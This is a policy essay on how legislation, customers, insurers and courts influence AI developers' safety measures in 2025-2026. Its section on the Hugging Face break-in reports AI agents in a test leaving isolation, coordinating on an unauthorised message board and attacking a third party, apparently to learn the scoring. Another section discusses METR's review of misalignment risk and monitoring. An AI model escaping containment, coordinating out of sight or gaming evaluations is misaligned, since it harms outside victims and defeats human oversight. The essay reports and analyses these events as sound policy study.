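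The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would go further. It would protect developers from lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their AI and a client is harmed. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, where it fails and what instructions it follows. Reckless developers would get no protection. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

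A safe harbour that rewards developers for publishing safety documents can weaken their incentive to fix the problems those documents reveal. Suppose a medical AI causes $20 million of harm a year, and the developer could halve that by spending $5 million. If the developer is liable for the harm, the fix reduces what it owes by $10 million. If publishing the documents removes its liability, the fix saves it nothing. Doctors would still be liable for their own mistakes, so they might insist on a safer product, but only if they could understand the documents and had other products to choose from.

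Outside certification would be a stronger condition if the certifier is independent. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to give developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing it as a process for designating qualified assessors and did not mention a defence.

The EU Code also works a little like a safe harbour. The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and can take their commitments into account when it sets fines.

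### How the debate changed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was backing state laws as a route to a national one. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this "reverse federalism". The idea is that if enough states pass matching laws, they create a national standard that Congress can adopt. He praised California and New York, and also Illinois, whose SB 315 added independent audits. But he warned states against "policy creep" and against carrying out technical reviews better left to federal experts.

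Two months later, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for mandatory national requirements, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also endorsed four California bills: SB 813 and three others on standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI hadn't previously supported some of them and said it had changed its position because of a recent jump in AI's abilities.

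#### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills were competing by then. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could have displaced all three states' laws on frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. It wanted a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

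In July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill's duties increase with a developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
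| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; pass a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Accept continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

These thresholds would cover a well-funded developer with little revenue. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending would count as large under them, but not under SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than $500 million in annual revenue.

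The auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, so a company could pass by faithfully following a bad one. In the assessment, the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. No American state law in the table above requires that judgement, and a company that only wanted to make its existing practice official would have little reason to accept it.

The standard is looser than it sounds. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage would therefore pass if its expected benefits were more than $50 billion. The benefits and the damage might fall on different people, and the developer would have an incentive to estimate the benefits generously.

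Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 caps the fine for each violation no matter how long it lasts. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify its order. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so the procedure would limit the government as well as the companies. That limit would be valuable to a company like Anthropic, which had withdrawn two new models in June and attributed the decision to the government.

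In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws and protect children. For now, companies would face stricter rules than they do under state law, but if the federal rules proved too weak, states could no longer add to them.

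In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays Reuters' reporting that Senate negotiators were considering a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and a government power to block unsafe releases. Their draft, which the senators had not published, would also override state AI laws.

None of this had become law by the autumn. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) points to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September and that any committee vote would have to wait until after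 the November election.

#### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had objected two years earlier to the outside evaluations and incident reporting proposed in SB 1047.

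OpenAI can claim some consistency, because it said in 2024 that regulation should come from the federal government, as ThePrint reported. It also gained new reasons for concern as models became more capable and after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Lehane now wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach, a rule that would have applied to OpenAI.

Others suspect OpenAI is choosing rules that suit it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, writes that a company asking for regulation "is usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes the state campaign as a backup plan, adopted after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation ran into trouble. But it also reports that Nathan Calvin,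 a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "pleasantly surprised" by its support for compulsory audits in Illinois.

Lehane argued in his July essay that policy should move towards preventing harm in advance, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Anthropic had argued nearly the opposite in 2024, when it objected to enforcement before any harm occurred. Both positions are defensible, but if legislators accepted both, companies would face weak enforcement before an accident and weak liability after it.

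A company's position on preemption is a fairly good test of what it wants. If Congress offered a bill with the same audits and fines but no override of state law, a company that mainly wanted national safety standards should still support it, while one that withdrew its support would show that it valued the override more. OpenAI's support for state laws in the meantime suggests that it might back such a bill, although it has always described those laws as a step towards a single standard.

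#### The White House accord

Trump and industry leaders, including those of Meta and xAI, signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits on the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled. The voluntary accord also calls for a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

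The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as one would expect if voluntary promises prepare the way for law. But Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology, and called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only strong liability, regulation and a change to the race itself would reduce the risks.

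The accord could prolong the deadlock in the Senate, though it can't have caused it, because the deadlock came first. A senator who dislikes regulation can now point to a promise from every major American developer. The view that the accord prepares the way for binding law will look much more plausible if Congress passes similar audit requirements in the next year or two, but if Congress drops the subject, the accord will look like a substitute for law.

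### Whether outside evaluators can do more than reassure

Most of these proposals rely on outside evaluators. Yew and Judge doubt that evaluators paid or chosen by developers will expose much. They compare such evaluators to the credit rating agencies that gave generous ratings to the banks that hired them, and note that the UK's AI Safety Institute often kept its results private.

The public learns little from an evaluator's approval unless the evaluator is willing to withhold it from unsafe models. Suppose half of all models are safe enough. If an evaluator approves 90% of those and 75% of the rest, an approved model has only a 55% chance of being safe enough. That chance rises to 86% if the evaluator approves just 15% of the rest.

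METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, showed in October 2026 that an evaluator can criticise a developer in public. METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

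METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from reading it. An evaluator hired only to make the company look good would be unlikely to publish such criticism.

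The review also supports the companies' long-standing argument that the science is immature. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a company's precautions were adequate, and METR found that one of the leading developers couldn't yet produce the evidence for a confident answer. Legislators can require disclosure, incident reports or honest statements about uncertainty without mature science, but they need much more of it to decide which models a company may release.

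METR could not make Anthropic change anything. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers somewhat more power. They would have access to unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The credit rating agencies faced no comparable penalty for ratings that were too generous.

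Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three deny this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

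OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company does need to control what it shares even with trusted evaluators, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and the public accounts don't make clear what the researchers shared. But whoever is right, a colleague who isn't sure what employees are allowed to share may tell the next evaluator less. The three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

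Current law does little to protect such employees. SB 53 covers certain staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't list private evaluators among the recipients. A law that relied on licensed verifiers could extend the same protection to anyone who answered their questions. It could also specify which secrets a verifier may see, so that employees wouldn't have to guess what they could share.

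## Whether customers, insurers and courts change what companies adopt

Congress hasn't yet required AI companies to pass audits, but carelessness can already cost them money. A customer such as a bank can refuse to renew its contract, an insurer can raise premiums, and a bereaved parent can sue. If this pressure works, companies should adopt safeguards soon after it increases.

As with legal motives, timing alone is weak evidence that outside pressure led a company to adopt a measure. The evidence is stronger if the company names the pressure as its reason, or if the measure protects only the people or countries that applied the pressure.

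### What business customers ask for

Many businesses that change AI suppliers say safety is one of their reasons. In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey of 600 American IT decision-makers, 46% named security and safety as a reason for changing models, 44% named price and 42% named performance. But in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% had switched suppliers in the previous year.

"Security and safety" also covers two different goals. A bank that wants to protect its records from thieves may not want to pay for a model that refuses to help terrorists. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, about half of the respondents whose organisations used AI had seen it cause at least one problem. The most common problem was inaccuracy, which usually hurts the business itself.

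Contracts show more clearly what customers insist on. Until March 2023, OpenAI could train its models on what businesses sent through its API unless they opted out. After developers criticised this, the company promised to use their data only with permission. That spring, Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT because engineers had pasted confidential code into it. In August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies and promised not to train on their data.

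People with personal accounts have received weaker privacy terms than business customers. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking them to let it train its models on their conversations, with the setting on by default. If they accepted, it would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers.

This difference within one company is fairly strong evidence that customers' bargaining power affects how much privacy they get. Businesses can negotiate terms, while an individual can only accept them, change a setting or leave. Many businesses have also promised their own clients confidentiality.

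Evidence that customers pay to protect strangers is much harder to find. When Anthropic stored business customers' requests for 30 days to help it catch hackers, the customers complained until it offered an alternative. Business customers seem to push developers mainly towards safeguards that protect the customers themselves, and they sometimes oppose other safeguards.

### A customer that punished restrictions

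The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further and punished its supplier Anthropic for contracts that banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The table shows how the dispute developed in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
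| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally decides that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in California rules against the government |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the designation by two votes to one |
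| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

This account of events up to March comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, call the designation unprecedented and note that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, takes the narrower view that it covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that most customers can therefore ignore it.

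#### What it cost Anthropic

At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. One financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, and another had cut a $10 million contract in half. Anthropic's finance chief estimated the harm to 2026 revenue at between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

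AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a brief news summary, reports that a $15 million deal was paused and that two financial companies wouldn't sign deals worth $80 million unless they could cancel at will. It also reports that Anthropic expected about $350 million in yearly public-sector revenue instead of more than $500 million.

Anthropic was asking the judge for urgent help, so it had a reason to describe the damage as severe. Losing all the private business in these examples would cost it $150 million, less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But the examples were not a full list, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

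The dispute may also have attracted customers. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on 28 February, according to LightSource. This is weak evidence of financial gain, because the chart counts downloads and most people who download a free chatbot never pay for it.

By June, the department itself said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026).

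#### What the courts decided

The two courts saw the department's motives differently. The appeals court's majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

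In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. Her ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. By 20 November, the full appeals court had not said whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will.

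This customer's reasons for acting are unusually clear. The department named the terms it disliked, set a deadline and carried out its threat within days. Anthropic still kept both restrictions, declaring that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the government provided only a small share of its revenue. A developer that earned most of its money from defence contracts would have had to choose between keeping the restrictions and staying in business. Other developers have also learned that a restriction can cost them more than the value of the contract it applies to.

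#### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic treats its views on safety as a financial risk, warning that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company mentions possible investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It also says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

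The prospectus also says that the dispute may cause "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan reports a further warning that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus because investors can sue over those they leave out. The warnings therefore show what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible, not how much the company expected to lose. But they do show that a safeguard can reduce revenue even when it costs almost nothing to run.

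### Lawsuits over harm to children

Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths and injuries of children, and the companies have often announced new protections soon after. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its early users were teenagers. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, brought the first such lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

| Pressure | What the company did |
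|---|---|
| 22 October 2024: a Florida mother sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | The same day, it announces stricter limits for minors, reminders that characters aren't real people, and notices after an hour's use |
| December 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, it announces a separate model for under-18s; activity reports for parents follow in March 2025 |
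| September–October 2025: more families sue, regulators ask questions and senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors | On 29 October, it announces age checks and an end to open-ended chats for under-18s from 25 November |
| 26 August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | It promises parental controls the same day and launches them on 29 September; automatic age prediction follows in January 2026 |

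Companies that announced new protections on the day they were sued must have started designing them earlier. Character.AI had known about the Florida boy's death for some time and may have been preparing for legal trouble or trying to prevent another death. The same-day announcements are therefore better evidence that companies want something to show when a lawsuit becomes public than that the lawsuit led them to start the work.

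The evidence is stronger for Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors, because the company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. This was a much bigger step than adding a reminder or a warning, although the company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but that recent cases had made it want to do so sooner. This suggests that outside pressure sped up work already under way. The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that nobody intervened. If so, OpenAI could already detect the danger. One of its new parental controls alerts parents when it detects that a teenager may be in acute distress.

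News reports, like lawsuits, can prompt companies to change their safety measures. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage, and within weeks said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

#### Whether the protections work

Parental controls help only if a parent links an account to the teenager's, and a teenager can avoid them by opening a second account. A Washington Post columnist who tested OpenAI's controls got around them within minutes. Age prediction should catch some of the teenagers the controls miss, but adults it mistakes for children may have to give up some privacy by sending a selfie or an identity document to prove their age.

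Changes to the model itself reach everyone who uses it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest model handled 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm as intended, up from 77% for an earlier version. This result is better evidence of improvement than a new settings page, but the test doesn't measure how many people the change helped.

#### What the courts added

In May 2025, a Florida judge let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed. She allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling increased the legal risk to chatbot companies from similar lawsuits.

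Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. A settlement compensates a family sooner than a trial would, but it leaves the law unclear, and other developers don't learn which precautions a jury would have considered adequate.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A regulator can act faster than a court. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, ten days after a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on people's data, told them too little about it and didn't check users' ages.

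OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI responded in two steps:

1. On 25 April it gave users everywhere a switch that kept their conversations out of training.
2. On 28 April it reopened ChatGPT in Italy with a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age check for Italians.

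The age check is the clearest example here of a regulator causing a company to adopt a safeguard. The Garante asked for it, OpenAI introduced it two days before the deadline, and only Italians had to complete it. The evidence that the regulator caused the training switch is weaker, because OpenAI introduced it worldwide while businesses were also complaining about confidentiality.

The age check had the clearest cause but probably protected people least, because users only had to state their age and a child could lie. The training switch gave people real control, although at first it also turned off their saved conversation history. A company rushing to satisfy a regulator may choose measures it can finish by the deadline, even if others would work better.

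OpenAI lost the Italian market in 2023 after an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and changed its service within a month of the order. The Garante didn't fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million fine over the company's handling of users' data. OpenAI appealed. The fine was a small threat compared with losing the Italian market.

### The Hugging Face break-in

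An accident can hurt people who never chose to deal with the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". CBS News reported that the company later backed mandatory audits. OpenAI then also proposed a requirement to notify victims of such breaches and said it had adopted new safety requirements.

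These steps, particularly the proposed duty to notify victims, fit the idea that the accident changed OpenAI's behaviour. But OpenAI gave a different reason for supporting more regulation, and supporting a law doesn't keep agents inside a test. Better evidence would come from repeating the July test and having an outside team check whether the agents could reach the internet or each other.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit came too late to have prompted most of these changes, though OpenAI may have expected to be sued. It could still matter a lot, because the state can demand internal documents showing what OpenAI knew about the risk and which precautions it rejected.

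### How insurance could reward safeguards

An insurer could press a company to be careful before anyone is hurt. It could inspect the company, charge it lower premiums if it has good safeguards, or refuse to cover it without them. But because insurance makes accidents cheaper for the company, it also gives the company less reason to prevent them, which economists call moral hazard.

Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot that could cause a $50 million accident. Better testing and monitoring would cost $1.2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of the accident from 4% to 1%. An insurer that covers the whole loss charges 25% more than it expects to pay out.

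| The company's position | What the safeguards save it each year | Are they worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay in full | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $10 million to lose | $0.3 million | No |
| Insured, at a price that reflects its safeguards | $1.875 million | Yes |
| Insured, at the same price whatever it does | Nothing | No |

Insurance makes the poor company careful if the insurer can recognise good safeguards, but makes the rich company careless if the insurer can't. A deductible, the part of a loss the company pays itself, would help in the second case, but in this example it would have to exceed $40 million, which the poor company could never pay.

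An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy, so both companies act as they would without insurance, and only the rich one buys the safeguards. An exclusion that applied only to companies without adequate testing would do more for safety than one that applied to everyone.

#### When insurers reduce harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an analysis from December 2025, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. It finds that these efforts add least when a product harms its buyers, because buyers and courts already punish carelessness. They could add most for rare catastrophes that hurt people who didn't buy the product.

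The analysis gives several reasons why developers neglect such catastrophes. Safety research is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to rivals. A disaster at one company would damage every developer's reputation. Founders of young companies tend to be too optimistic. An insurer that covered several developers would avoid some of these problems, because research that prevented an accident at any of them would save the insurer money. Car insurers already fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the ratings.

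There is good evidence from the oil and gas industry that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. In 2019, Judson Boomhower studied producers in Texas after the state had made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Environmental damage fell, and about 5% of producers left the market. Most of those that left were small, which lends some support to the worry that safety rules favour big companies, though they also tended to have poorer environmental records.

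The argument about bankruptcy now applies less to the leading AI developers. According to the 2025 analysis, a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, and a liability of that size would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic has since become worth more than $1 trillion, so it could almost certainly raise $20 billion. But a $20 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

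Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The analysis accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but argues that preventing smaller disasters should also make the largest ones less likely.

#### What policies cover now

AI companies mostly rely on ordinary business insurance. Depending on the policy, it may pay when faulty software costs a customer money, when a product injures someone, or when a security failure exposes data. Large customers often won't buy from a developer without such cover, so a developer that an insurer turned down could also lose sales.

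According to the analysis, brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen by late 2025, such as false answers and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Coverage for catastrophes was more limited, because policies generally excluded war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and capped the payout for any one claim.

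Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. A blanket exclusion applies however careful a developer is, so the only reason it gives developers to improve is that they would now bear the losses themselves.

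Some newer insurance policies reward testing more directly. In 2025, Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover that pays if a chatbot performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy might pay for the resulting losses. To sell this kind of cover, an insurer has to measure how the product behaves, not just read the company's internal policies.

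The largest developers can buy only limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure.

#### A compulsory insurer for developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. It also recommends that governments forbid developers to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a developer would then be paying premiums to itself.

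American nuclear power companies share the cost of accidents. If one reactor causes damage beyond its own insurance, every operator can owe up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, whoever was at fault. Each company therefore has a reason to care whether the others operate safely. AI developers in a similar scheme might inspect each other more strictly than a government would, or they might agree to be lenient with each other to keep premiums low.

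An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote the analysis. The company would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though it didn't fund the research. The author acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, or accepted box-ticking instead of better precautions.

AI insurance could run into a problem already seen in cyber insurance. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that after a data breach, the lawyers who manage the response often discourage investigators from writing a full report, because victims could use it in court. The company may then learn less about how to prevent the next breach. An AI insurer could avoid this by paying claims only if the company allows a full, confidential investigation, provided the law kept the report out of lawsuits.

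### Which harms lead to action

Companies have acted fastest on harms with an identifiable victim and a clear link to their product. Adam Raine's parents could show what ChatGPT had told him because his conversations were stored on his phone. Hugging Face, a technology company, could investigate its own computers. In Italy, the Garante could act for millions of people without waiting for any of them to prove a loss.

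Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Bengio and colleagues note that criminals' use of AI for fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is is limited. Because these harms are hard to trace and measure, developers can expect few lawsuits over them.

Even when a type of harm leads to lawsuits, most cases of it stay hidden. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some. But giving each of a million people a slightly worse answer could do more harm in total than the few cases that lead to lawsuits, and no family could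 prove that the worse answer harmed their relative.

Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to trace to a product. If years of relying on a chatbot made students worse at writing, they could not easily separate the chatbot's effect from that of their schools and phones. By the time researchers had measured the harm, the developer would have replaced the model many times.

Investors also overlook harms to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the prospectus covers risks to investors at length but gives little space to risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. Such a document could make hidden harms more visible, but it would change companies' incentives only if someone could sue or fine them for leaving out a danger, as investors can sue over omissions from a prospectus.

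Legislators could also make it easier to sue over AI harms. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft House bill that aims to do this. For scams and slow harms, though, the main obstacle is proof, and a right to sue helps little if victims can't show which company is responsible.

### Measuring outcomes instead of documents

Legal pressure reliably leads companies to produce documents. After a lawsuit, a company can publish a safety plan, hire an adviser and add a settings page, all of which help in court even if users are no safer. To find out whether users are safer, researchers would need to measure what the model does and what happens to people.

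The easiest measure is how a model behaves in a fixed set of realistic conversations. An independent tester could run the same 1,000 conversations with a company's models before and after a lawsuit, and do the same with the models of a rival that nobody had sued. If harmful answers fell from 20% to 8% at the first company and from 20% to 18% at its rival, the lawsuit would be a plausible cause of most of the difference. The tester would have to keep the conversations secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

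Injuries matter more than test results, but they are rare, so researchers need data on very large numbers of people. Suppose one teenage user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each year and a new safeguard halves that rate. Researchers would expect 5 cases a year among a million teenagers with the safeguard and 10 among a million without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With ten million in each group, they would expect 50 and 100, which would be convincing. Only the largest companies have that many young users, so a study would need their cooperation or a law requiring it.

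A company could make such a study possible by introducing a safeguard in randomly chosen regions first. It would have a good reason not to delay a safeguard it knew would save lives, but it often doesn't know whether parental controls or age prediction would.

Insurers will eventually have useful data too. They could publish the number of claims per million users for companies with and without each safeguard, while keeping the companies anonymous. Careful companies may adopt more safeguards and also have fewer accidents for other reasons, so the best comparison would follow the same companies before and after an insurer began to require a safeguard.

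Researchers would also need the company's internal plans from before the lawsuit or accident to show that pressure caused a change. If OpenAI was already planning to release parental controls in December 2025 when the Raines sued, the lawsuit brought the release forward by about two months. If OpenAI had already rejected the controls, the lawsuit made a much bigger difference. Courts can order companies to produce such plans, but a settlement usually keeps them from the public.
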